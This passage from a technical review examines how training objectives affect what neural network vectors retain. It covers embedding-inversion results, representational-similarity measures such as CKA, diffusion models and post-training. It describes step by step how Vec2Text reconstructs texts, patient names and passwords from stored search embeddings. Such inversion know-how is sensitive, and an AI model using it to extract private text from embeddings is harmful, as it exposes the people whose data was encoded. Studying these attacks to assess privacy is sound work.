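where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the encoder uses ±0.1 instead, the guess is correct with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%. The guess carries about 0.02 bits in the first case and 0.84 bits in the second. Without noise, both versions hold the whole bit.

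A trained network normally adds no random noise, but other things can disturb its vectors. Computers round them to save memory. Other facts about the message may also shift the same coordinate, and a reader that cannot separate these effects has to treat them as noise. Averaging can help if the disturbances are independent. Averaging over 100 tokens that all carry the faint bit reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.005, and the guess is again correct 97.7% of the time.

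The faint version can be hard for a limited probe to read even without noise. Developers often penalise large weights when they fit a probe, to prevent overfitting. Suppose this keeps the weight on the urgency coordinate at 10 or below. If the coordinate is ±0.1, the probe can give the correct answer a probability of 73%, so the readable information is 0.55 bits. If it is ±0.01, the probability is 52.5% and the readable information is 0.07 bits. The probe still favours the correct answer every time, but so slightly that almost any other influence on its score could reverse the answer.

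### Rebuilding a text from its last vector

One way to measure how much of a text can be read from a vector is to train a network to rebuild the text from it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) applies this test to encoders with different training objectives. Badger froze each encoder and trained a decoder, usually of the same size and design, to reproduce all 512 input tokens from the encoder's final-layer vector at the last token. The score is the share of tokens the decoder placed correctly in web texts it had not seen.

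Badger tested small transformers and masked mixers, which combine positions with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Some of the encoders were autoencoders, which learn to compress a text into a vector from which a decoder can rebuild it.

| Training of the encoder | Tokens recovered, masked mixer | Tokens recovered, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Next-token prediction | 5.5% | 5.0% |
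| Next-token prediction, then contrastive retrieval | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Autoencoding | 77.0% | 33.5% |
| Autoencoding, then contrastive retrieval | 5.5% | not reported |

The decoders recovered very little from any encoder whose final objective was not autoencoding, given that always guessing a common word such as "the" would get a few percent of tokens right. Vector size cannot explain this, because the autoencoders had vectors of the same size. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, so training does little to make the model store the whole text in the last vector.

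The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that the objective matters. A decoder could initially recover most of the text from this encoder's vectors, but a new decoder recovered almost nothing after the encoder was trained contrastively to match related texts. The objective can therefore make a large amount of information unreadable, at least to this kind of decoder.

Badger's decoding test cannot show that the information is gone. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that even an untrained transformer gives every text its own vector if it meets their conditions, yet Badger's decoder recovered only 4.7% of tokens from the vectors of such a transformer. Badger accepts that language models almost always give different texts different vectors. But he calls a model invertible only if someone can find a way to recover the text with a feasible amount of computation, which he sets at about 96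 hours on a V100 graphics processor. His results are therefore compatible with the theorem.

The autoencoders also test how much information a new decoder can recover. The masked-mixer autoencoder reproduced 91.8% of tokens with its original decoder, which was trained alongside the encoder. A new decoder trained on the frozen encoder reproduced only 77.0%, so it missed information that was certainly present. The shortfall could be larger for next-token encoders, since they weren't trained to make the text easy to reconstruct.

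### Larger released models

Badger repeated the test on three larger models. Two are next-token models, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, that had more than a thousand times the training compute of his own. The third, BERT large, learned mainly by filling in missing words.

| Length of text | BERT large | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 40.2% | 34.8% | 35.7% |
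| 64 tokens | 11.6% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 tokens | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 tokens | 6.0% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

At 512 tokens, much more training made almost no difference. The decoders recovered over a third of the text at 16 tokens, or about six tokens, and seven or eight tokens at 64. They may therefore have read a roughly fixed amount from each vector and guessed the rest.

The decoder recovered 72.3% of the tokens from BERT's vectors for 16-token texts from mathematical web pages, compared with 40.2% for general web text. Predictable text requires less information from the vector because the decoder can fill in more of it from what it has learned about such texts.

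### Guessing, checking and correcting

A much stronger reader produced very different results. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to recover texts from the single vectors that search systems store for each document. One of their encoders was GTR-base, which learned to give related texts similar vectors. Their method, Vec2Text, assumes that an attacker can run the encoder on new text:

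1. A trained decoder makes a first guess at the text from the target vector.
2. The encoder turns this guess into a vector.
3. A second trained network takes the guess, the two vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times. In its strongest version it also keeps several candidate texts at each round, choosing those whose vectors are closest to the target. This is called beam search.

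For one sentence about a German glass artist, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birthday and birthplace, and the fourth guess was exactly right.

Morris and colleagues tried to reconstruct 32-token Wikipedia passages from their GTR-base vectors. The first guess was never exactly right, but fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of passages exactly, and adding beam search raised this to 92.0%. The vectors were the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the decoding method. If they had stopped at the first guess, GTR-base would have appeared to lose the exact wording of every passage.

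Correction works so well because checking a guess is much easier than inverting the encoder. A decoder that guesses once has to learn the whole mapping from vectors back to texts, whereas Vec2Text only has to find a text whose vector matches the target. After each guess, it can measure how far the guess's vector is from the target.

Many of the recovered details seem unnecessary for a search encoder. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names from vectors of medical notes with invented patient names. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main result, recovering 94% of the 32-token passages exactly, and then tested the method on leaked passwords. With an OpenAI encoder, they recovered 36% of weak passwords and 4% of strong ones, which can be long strings of random characters. With GTR-base they recovered none, possibly because the decoder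 for that encoder had trained on less data.

### Fine detail in small differences

Morris and colleagues also added random noise to GTR-base's vectors, which tests whether exact wording depends on small differences between them. A small amount of noise barely lowered search quality, from 0.302 to 0.296 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the BLEU score, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 80 to 10. General subject matter evidently makes large differences between vectors, while exact wording, like the faint bit, depends on small ones.

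Rounding had a similar effect. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the vectors to 8 bits. On one collection of arguments, search quality stayed at 0.281 while the BLEU score fell from 59 to 19. But the decoders in both studies were trained only on clean vectors. A decoder trained on noisy or rounded vectors might recover more, so these drops are an upper limit on how much information the noise or rounding destroyed.

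### Why recovery rates differ so much

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. The rate was 24.5% for general instructions, 14.4% for Wikipedia passages and 9.8% for short pieces of code. Mistral's encoder gave lower rates in every category.

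How much text can be recovered from GTR-base vectors depends heavily on the method. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9.0% of Wikipedia passages, compared with 92.0% in the original study. They warn that their test is not a matched replication, since the data, training and search all differed. But both studies used the same encoder, so these figures cannot both measure how much information its vectors hold.

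The table compares some of the results. The last column shows either texts recovered exactly or single tokens placed correctly. The exact measure is much stricter, because a decoder can get most of a text right and still score zero.

| Study and encoder | Text | Reader | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, GTR-base | 32 tokens, Wikipedia | One guess | 0% of texts |
| Morris and colleagues, GTR-base | 32 tokens, Wikipedia | 50 corrections and beam search | 92% of texts |
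| Elaasar and Lopes, GTR-base | 60–80 characters, Wikipedia | Up to 5 corrections | 9% of texts |
| Morris and colleagues, OpenAI ada-002 | About 81 tokens, web search passages | 50 corrections and beam search | 8% of texts |
| Badger, Llama 1B | 16 tokens, general web text | One guess | 35% of tokens |
| Badger, Llama 1B | 512 tokens, general web text | One guess | 5% of tokens |

Much of the gap between Badger's results and those of Morris and colleagues comes from text length. GTR-base represents a passage with 768 numbers, or 24 per token for a 32-token passage but 1.5 per token for a 512-token one. Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens from OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. They did not test texts longer than 128 tokens.

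Shorter texts are not always easier to recover, because recovery also depends on the text lengths the decoder was trained on. Seputis and colleagues tested a decoder trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 8.1% of the 81-token texts, which matches the original study, but only 4.8% of the 32-token ones. A decoder trained for 32 tokens had recovered 60.9%. A similar mismatch may also have lowered the rates Elaasar and Lopes measured, because they used short texts with decoders trained on passages of up to 128 tokens.

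The type of text affects how much the decoder can guess. Many health questions begin with familiar phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", while one misplaced bracket can spoil a piece of code. Elaasar and Lopes did not test what their decoder would write without the correct vector, so some of the 47.4% may come from the decoder's familiarity with common questions. The low rate for code does not show that the encoder discards code.

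The number of vectors the reader receives also matters. Badger's decoder had only the last vector, although a transformer computes one at every position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used GPT-2's final-layer vectors at all ten positions of 10-token prompts. Their method uses gradients to search for each token in turn. A quick search recovered 35.0% of prompts from general web text exactly, a longer one 66.9%, and the most thorough one 97.5%. Most of the failures were near misses, often on common words such as articles, and a wider search fixed them. The quick search's low score therefore mostly reflected the limits of the search rather than information missing from GPT-2's vectors.

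### Image details that no question asked about

Rebuilding a whole text from a vector is a demanding test. With a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, a 512-token text can hold up to about 6,700 bits, while identifying one of eight colours takes only 3 bits. A vector that can't be used to rebuild the text can still be enough to identify the colour, and monitoring usually requires only a few facts.

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this easier kind of reading with their yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. They report that nearly all features of the scene were readable from the best layer with near-ceiling accuracy.

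This description fits some features better than others. In all three models, probes identified the object's shape with 100% accuracy, but every question had mentioned the shape. Accuracy was 78–85% for colour (guessing would give 12%), 78–84% for material (50%) and 83–89% for size (50%). Questions mentioned these features only when they were needed to identify the object. For features of other objects in the scene, accuracy ranged from 56% to 87% (50%). Probes could usually read these features, but often with many errors.

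The results were stronger for ordinary photographs. A probe at the position where the model wrote its answer could predict with 93–94% accuracy whether the picture contained a person, even when this was irrelevant to the question.

Less of this information was readable from the output scores. The scores for "yes" and "no" gave no better than 50% accuracy on whether a person was present. Accuracy rose to 73–84% when the number of top scores used was twice the number of layers in the model, and to 90–92% with several hundred scores. Accuracy was at most 62% with only the 20 highest scores for each answer, which some companies' services let outsiders see.

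Scores were also higher for features the question mentioned. This is partial selection of the kind the information bottleneck predicts, but it occurs gradually and mostly at the output. A general-purpose model has to serve many targets, so training should favour keeping unmentioned features readable inside the network.

### Distinct vectors that appear compressed

A coarse measure of information can fall even while a network keeps every input distinct. Suppose an encoder stores a message's subject and urgency on two coordinates, each as +1 or −1, so the four possible messages have widely separated vectors. If a researcher divides each coordinate into bins 0.5 wide, with one bin centred on zero, the four vectors fall into different bins and the estimate is 2 bits.

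Now suppose training shrinks the urgency coordinate to ±0.01. Both values fall into the central bin, so the bins distinguish only the subject and the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the four vectors still differ, so the network is still injective and the true mutual information is still 2 bits. Multiplying the urgency coordinate by 100 would restore the original arrangement.

The estimator that Conklin and colleagues used for language models would probably also miss the urgency bit, because the vectors for urgent and non-urgent messages on the same subject would differ in direction by only about one degree.

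*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no two prompts with the same last-token vector in the Llama 3 and Qwen models it tested, even after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. But with longer texts or coarser rounding, the vectors for the pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart were closer together relative to how much the prompts differed. These prompts remained distinct, but less noise would be enough to confuse them.

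### Where the dispute stands

Failed recovery is weak evidence that information is gone, but if Vec2Text reconstructs an unusual password from a vector, the vector must have contained a lot of information about the password. Successful recoveries are evidence against the strong version of the selection view, which holds that training removes whatever the target does not require. Search encoders kept names and exact wording, and image-and-text models kept facts that their answers did not need.

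The retention view is less useful in practice than it first appears. After contrastive training, Badger's autoencoder could recover almost no readable text, whether or not each text still had its own vector. A developer with a small probe and a few thousand labelled examples could not use information that Badger's decoder failed to extract. Rounding can also erase faint information permanently. If a company rounds its stored vectors so coarsely that +0.01 and −0.01 both become zero, no one can later recover the bit from that coordinate.

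The evidence therefore fits a combination of the two views. The architecture tends to keep inputs distinct, while the objective strongly affects how much each fact changes the vectors. Facts that matter to the training target should usually be easier to read, but other facts can remain readable, especially in a model that serves many purposes.

These studies do not show how much more readable a given fact is under one objective than another. Badger compared objectives with the same kind of decoder, but on 512-token texts that were too long for it to recover much from any next-token or contrastive encoder. Morris and colleagues used a much stronger decoding method, but only on search encoders. A fairer comparison would apply the same correction method to short texts, using next-token and contrastive encoders of the same size trained on the same data.

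## Do encoders trained on different objectives represent the same things?

The reconstruction experiments examined one encoder at a time. Researchers can also run two encoders on the same inputs and compare how each relates those inputs to one another, as Huh and colleagues did. For example, they can check whether two photographs whose representations are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

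### Centred kernel alignment

The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version works in these steps:

1. Run both models on the same n inputs, and stack each model's vectors as the rows of a matrix. Call the two matrices X and Y.
2. Subtract the average from each column, so that both sets of vectors are centred on zero.
3. Compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each is a table with the dot product of every pair of inputs in one model.
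4. Treat each table as one long list of numbers, and take the cosine between the two lists.

The result runs from 0 to 1 and equals

CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 language models, chose CKA because rotating a model's vectors or scaling them all by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. Two models that differ only in these ways therefore score 1.

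CKA is much less sensitive to facts that make only a small difference to the vectors. Suppose one encoder stores a message's subject as ±1 and its urgency as ±0.1, and another stores only the subject. If all four kinds of message are equally common, the CKA between the encoders is 0.9999, although a probe can read urgency only from the first. If the first encoder stored urgency as ±1, the CKA would be 0.71. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out, a global score like this does not identify which features two models share.

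### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The other main measure is the one Huh and colleagues used to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the average share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

where Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i) are the lists of the k inputs nearest to input i in the two models. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, and it ignores the arrangement of everything outside the lists.

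For example, suppose an encoder places messages in three tight, equally large groups along a line, with chat at −1, work at 0 and attack requests at 1. A second encoder keeps the groups intact but swaps the positions of work and attack requests. If each group has more than k messages and the same internal layout in both encoders, every message keeps the same k nearest neighbours, so the overlap is 1. But the CKA is only about 0.25, and a single threshold can no longer separate attack requests from the rest.

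### Similarity on one set of images and on another

Studies of convergence often measure similarity on a single collection of inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether such results hold more widely. They compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections, which included everyday photographs, textures and medical images. The models had three kinds of objective:

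- Supervised models learned to assign pictures to labelled categories.
- Image-text models, such as CLIP, learned to match pictures with text.
- Self-supervised models learned from pictures alone, for example by matching two views of the same picture or filling in hidden parts.

For each collection, Ciernik and colleagues computed the CKA of every pair of models, then correlated these scores between collections. The average correlation over all pairs of collections was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so scores on one collection account for a little over half of the variation in scores on another. If model A resembles model B more than it resembles model C on one set of images, it usually does on another, but there are many exceptions.

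The training objective had the largest effect on how well similarities between models carried over from one collection to another. They carried over best between self-supervised models and worst between image-text and supervised models. Model size mattered less, and transformers did not differ significantly from convolutional networks, an older design for vision.

Image-text models resembled each other most, while self-supervised models were less alike but kept the same pattern of similarities across image collections. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that captions and category labels tie a representation to particular categories, which fit poorly when the images show something else. They also consider the simpler explanation that researchers usually take a self-supervised model's representations from a layer further removed from the training task.

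The study cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data, because only image-text models were trained on the largest collections, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, were supervised.

The results also show that good models do not always converge on similar representations. On collections limited to one kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, which covers many subjects, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. Different representations can apparently support good performance when a picture contains many clues.

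### Similarity that arises by chance

CKA scores also depend on the width of the vectors. If two models' vectors consist of independent random numbers, with n inputs and d dimensions, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.8, even though the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Real vectors vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this chance level, but it still rises with width. The chance level for overlap among k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

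In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that depth also distorts similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 32-layer models give 1,024. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more alike.

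Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Compute the score to be reported, such as the best match over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its vector for one picture is paired with the other model's vector for an unrelated caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer, and compute the best match again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold t that only 5% of the scores exceed.
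4. Report (score − t)/(1 − t), or zero if the score is below t.

If the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. Identical representations still score 1.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with their captions and largely following the set-up of Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. So as the language models became more capable, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were.

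Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared neighbourhoods, a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. The agreement is also modest in absolute terms. The highest overlap Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, which is far above chance but leaves most neighbours different. The models also differed in both training data and objective, so the study does not isolate the effect of either.

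### Shared relations, different distances

CKA compares all the inputs and uses numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap compares only nearby inputs and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences.

To compare models globally without comparing distances directly, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two models' trees have in common. On the same kind of test with 204 pairs of models, every pair scored significantly above chance on both this measure and neighbour overlap. Both scores generally rose with model size, and they ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You and colleagues conclude that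 relations converge globally as well as locally.

The tree measure partly reflects local structure, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the tree's links. The two measures would therefore be correlated even if models agreed on little beyond close neighbours.

You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. After scaling each model's distances to a common range, they multiplied each shared link by

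exp(−|log dₓ − log dᵧ| / τ)

where dₓ and dᵧ are the link's lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the requirement stricter. The table shows how much of the original alignment remained. Its second column gives the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other.

| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour alignment left | Tree alignment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
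| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At τ = 0.01, a difference of 10% counts as almost complete disagreement, so the drop to about 5% is unsurprising. The better evidence is that the advantage of larger models shrank as the requirement became stricter. Larger models agreed more on which inputs belong together, but their agreement on exact distances improved much less. You and colleagues found the same pattern with video and text, and with another distance measure.

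### What a linear reader needs

A linear probe measures how far vectors extend along a direction. When CKA equals 1, a developer can rotate, rescale and shift an old probe to match the new model, and it will work as well as before.

Shared neighbours guarantee much less. In the example with chat, work and attack requests, a classifier that labels each message by its nearest labelled neighbours would work on both encoders if it had labelled examples from each. The original linear probe would fail on the second encoder, and so would a new one trained there, because attack requests lie between the other two groups. Real vectors have many more dimensions, so a new linear probe would often find a direction that separates the groups. But the old direction and threshold might not work, even if the encoders share neighbours.

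A linear map may still translate between two models when their distances differ. If one model stretches the urgency direction to twice its length and leaves the others unchanged, distances change unevenly, but a matrix that halves this direction restores them. A developer can fit such a matrix from inputs that both models have encoded. This takes more data than fitting a rotation, and it fails if the models differ by more than a linear map. In Dar's experiments, near-rotations translated between text encoders, which shows that some pairs of models agree much better than the vision and language models did.

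### An "accident" feature in CLIP

Similarity scores do not identify what two models have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) examined this directly by training sparse autoencoders on vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model that learns without captions. They then looked at the pictures that activated each feature most.

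One CLIP feature responded to photographs of car accidents and crashed planes, and to cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature did not respond reliably to the same pictures, and the photographs that activated it most strongly in a large collection did not show crashes. Another CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps.

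Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to language. This explanation fits the account of contrastive learning in which the matched pairs determine what information an encoder needs to keep. A photograph and a cartoon of a crash may both have captions containing the word "crash", so training pushes CLIP to represent the two images similarly. Training on matched views of a single photograph doesn't link it to the cartoon.

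The comparison does not prove that the training objective caused the difference, because CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different data. DINOv2's data may have included fewer cartoons of crashes. A missing feature is also weak evidence of missing information, because two dictionaries trained on the same model often share fewer than half their features. DINOv2 might represent accidents through a combination of features for crumpled metal, smoke and vehicles, and a probe trained on labelled accidents could still detect that combination. The comparison shows only that a single direction for "accident" was easy to find in CLIP and that the same search did not find one in DINOv2.

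### Small language models with one architecture

Holding the architecture fixed rules out one of these alternative explanations. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models with two hidden layers on an artificial language. One model learned to predict the next token, one learned to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and one learned both tasks. All three did well. The prediction model produced grammatical sentences 91% of the time, and the grammaticality model judged every test sentence correctly.

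For each layer, Yang and colleagues made a table of how different the layer's representations of every pair of sentences were, then correlated the tables of different models. They also trained each of the two single-task models ten times from different random starting weights to measure how similar two models are when only those weights differ.

| Models compared | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
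| Two prediction models | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two grammaticality models | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Grammaticality model and combined model | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Prediction model and combined model | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Prediction model and grammaticality model | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Models trained on the same objective had correlations of at least 0.7 (first two rows), so random variation between training runs alone is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.08 in the last row. The combined model somewhat resembled both of the others, as one would expect if each task imposes its own requirements.

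Yang and colleagues also trained a model to judge grammaticality from reward alone, and it averaged 96% accuracy over ten runs. Their main aim was to compare the models with brain scans of 102 adults learning the same language. The reward-trained model did not significantly match the scans. The model trained on correct labels matched some brain areas, though the pattern varied a lot between runs. This suggests, though only indirectly, that two models can perform the same task well and still arrange their representations differently.

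The prediction and grammaticality models differed in their training inputs as well as their objectives, as Yang and colleagues caution. A model has to see ungrammatical sentences to learn to reject them. The tables also compare how representations are arranged, not what information they contain, so the prediction model might contain full information about grammaticality in a direction that has little effect on distances. Finally, these models are tiny and have one or two narrow tasks, whereas the argument for convergence concerns large models that have to perform many tasks.

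### Predicting the next token or a hidden one

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) is a larger-scale study that measures usefulness for later tasks instead of similarity. It compares causal training, which is next-token prediction, with masked training, in which the model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Models of the same size had the same architecture and saw the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on labelled data for several tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the models with 610 million parameters. The masked model was trained with 40% of its tokens hidden.

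| Task | Masked training | Causal training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences and sentence pairs | 87.0 | 83.6 |
| Labelling names in a text | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 62.8 | 42.1 |
| Retrieving relevant documents | 79.6 | 76.2 |

The choice of objective made a large difference to finding answers but hardly any to labelling names. Much of the gap in finding answers came from one of the three test collections, where the masked model scored 39.9 and the causal model 0.4. On another, the scores were 77.8 and 69.4.

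As model size increased from 210 million to 1 billion parameters, masked training's lead grew from 2.1 to 5.6 points on classification and from 10 to 26 points on finding answers, but shrank from 3.0 to 1.3 points on retrieval. This is evidence against a simple version of the convergence view, in which differences between objectives fade with size, although 1 billion parameters is small by current standards.

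Part of the gap comes from the attention pattern used in training rather than the prediction task. During causal training, each position can attend only to earlier ones, but during fine-tuning all the models could attend in both directions, and the causal models had little data for adapting to this change. The researchers gave a causal model 22,000 more steps of training with the masked objective, about half the length of its original training. This closed the gap on retrieval and finding answers, and on classification the model beat one trained with the masked objective throughout. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, none of these scores measures what a probe could have read from the original vectors.

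### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models extend masked training to generating text. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to almost all, and the model learns to restore them. To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over many steps, in any order.

In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 was trained by next-token prediction and LLaDA by diffusion from the start. Dream-7B started with Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained by diffusion. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between a token's vectors in successive layers of each model. In LLaDA, this similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 layers, so these layers barely changed the vectors'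 direction. Qwen2.5 had no such stretch of layers.

Skipping layers confirmed the difference. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems with six layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept 82% with two skipped and 42% with four. A finding about which layers matter most in a next-token model may therefore be wrong for a diffusion model. However, the three models were not matched in training data, so diffusion may not be the whole cause. Two models with similar profiles across layers may also represent different facts.

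Dream-7B was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights and closely matched its profile despite diffusion training. A model's initial weights can therefore matter more than its latest training objective, at least for this property.

Dream-7B did not keep every property of Qwen2.5. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both models and on LLaDA. Once they had decided whether to train on hidden or visible positions, the autoencoders produced interpretable features for the diffusion models. Replacing a layer's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a next-token model's predictions worse, because the reconstruction is imperfect, but in the early layers of Dream-7B and LLaDA it sometimes made them better. Researchers who judge an autoencoder by the change in prediction error therefore cannot assume that the same change indicates the same quality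 in both kinds of model.

The exact form of the diffusion loss may also affect what a model represents. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared two diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD, with the same architecture and training data but different losses. The dictionary features that best distinguished topic, sentiment and style had an average cosine similarity of 0.08 between the two models. MDLM's features aligned better with those of Dream-7B (0.23) and LLaDA (0.15), which are more than 50 times larger than MDLM but use the same family of loss.

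Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the objective shapes features more than the architecture does. But all three figures are low, and they are hard to interpret without a score for two training runs of the same model, which Yang and colleagues had in their experiment. Zhou and colleagues also made a measurement that is easier to interpret, adding up how strongly the selected features separated the two sides of each contrast, such as positive and negative reviews. At the layer they compared, SEDD's total was 2.1 times MDLM's for sentiment and 3.4 times for formality, but 0.8 times for topic. Both models represented all three properties, but changing the loss affected some much more than others.

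### Which findings carried over

Models trained on different objectives were most alike in how they broadly grouped inputs. Their groupings overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two diffusion models separated topics about equally well. Researchers could also apply existing methods to a new kind of model, training a new feature dictionary on it and getting usable results. Exact distances, individual features and the roles of different layers were much less consistent across models.

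This means the developer with an urgency probe is more likely to succeed by training a new probe on the new encoder than by reusing the old one. It also suggests that a probe for a message's subject is more likely to keep working after a change of encoder than a probe for tone or urgency, since tone and urgency may have little effect on which messages lie close together.

The evidence that the objective causes the differences is strongest for the small GPT models, because repeated runs show how much the results vary when the objective stays the same. In the comparisons of large released models, training data and starting weights could also explain the differences. None of these studies compared a contrastive encoder with a next-token model trained on the same text.

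## Does reward tuning change what a language model keeps?

Dream-7B closely resembled Qwen2.5, the model whose weights it started from, even after training with a different objective. Chat assistants also start from a trained model, called the base model, whose weights developers change in several further stages called post-training. These stages could remove information from the model's representations, make that information easier or harder to read, or change only what the model does with it.

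### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token prediction loss as pretraining, but on a much narrower range of selected text, usually prompts with good answers. SFT usually comes before reward tuning but is not a form of it.

Preference optimisation learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It treats

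r̂(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

as the reward of answer y to prompt x, where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. It then minimises the average of

−log σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂))

where y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. As Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, point out, this is a contrastive loss with a single negative. The answers come from a fixed collection, so the model does not have to write any.

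In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker determines the reward for the model's own answers, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. It checks only the outcome, so the model can reach it in any way.

Because of these differences, findings from one stage may not hold at another. SFT usually trains the model on text from other sources, while RLVR trains it on its own answers. Some effects also appear only at a later stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a 2026 paper, followed six versions of a model trained on different data at the end of pretraining. After SFT, they were within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. After the same DPO recipe, their refusal rates diverged, and the version trained on safety data refused significantly more harmful requests than four of the other five.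 Each version had only one DPO run, so chance may explain part of the gap.

### Effective rank

Li and colleagues measured how post-training changes the spread of a model's vectors. They collected the final-layer vector at the last token of many texts and found the directions along which these vectors vary. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

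Vectors that vary equally along ten directions have an effective rank of 10, and vectors that vary along only one have an effective rank of 1.

Li and colleagues mainly studied Tülu 3.1, a series of models with 8 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints from every training stage. Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. They also gave the models competition mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than the checkpoint it started from when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256.

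Suppose, for example, that the starting model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the tuned model solves the same 60% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. With 16 attempts, the starting model solves 56% of the problems, slightly fewer than the tuned model. With 256 attempts, it solves almost all of them, while the tuned model still solves 60%.

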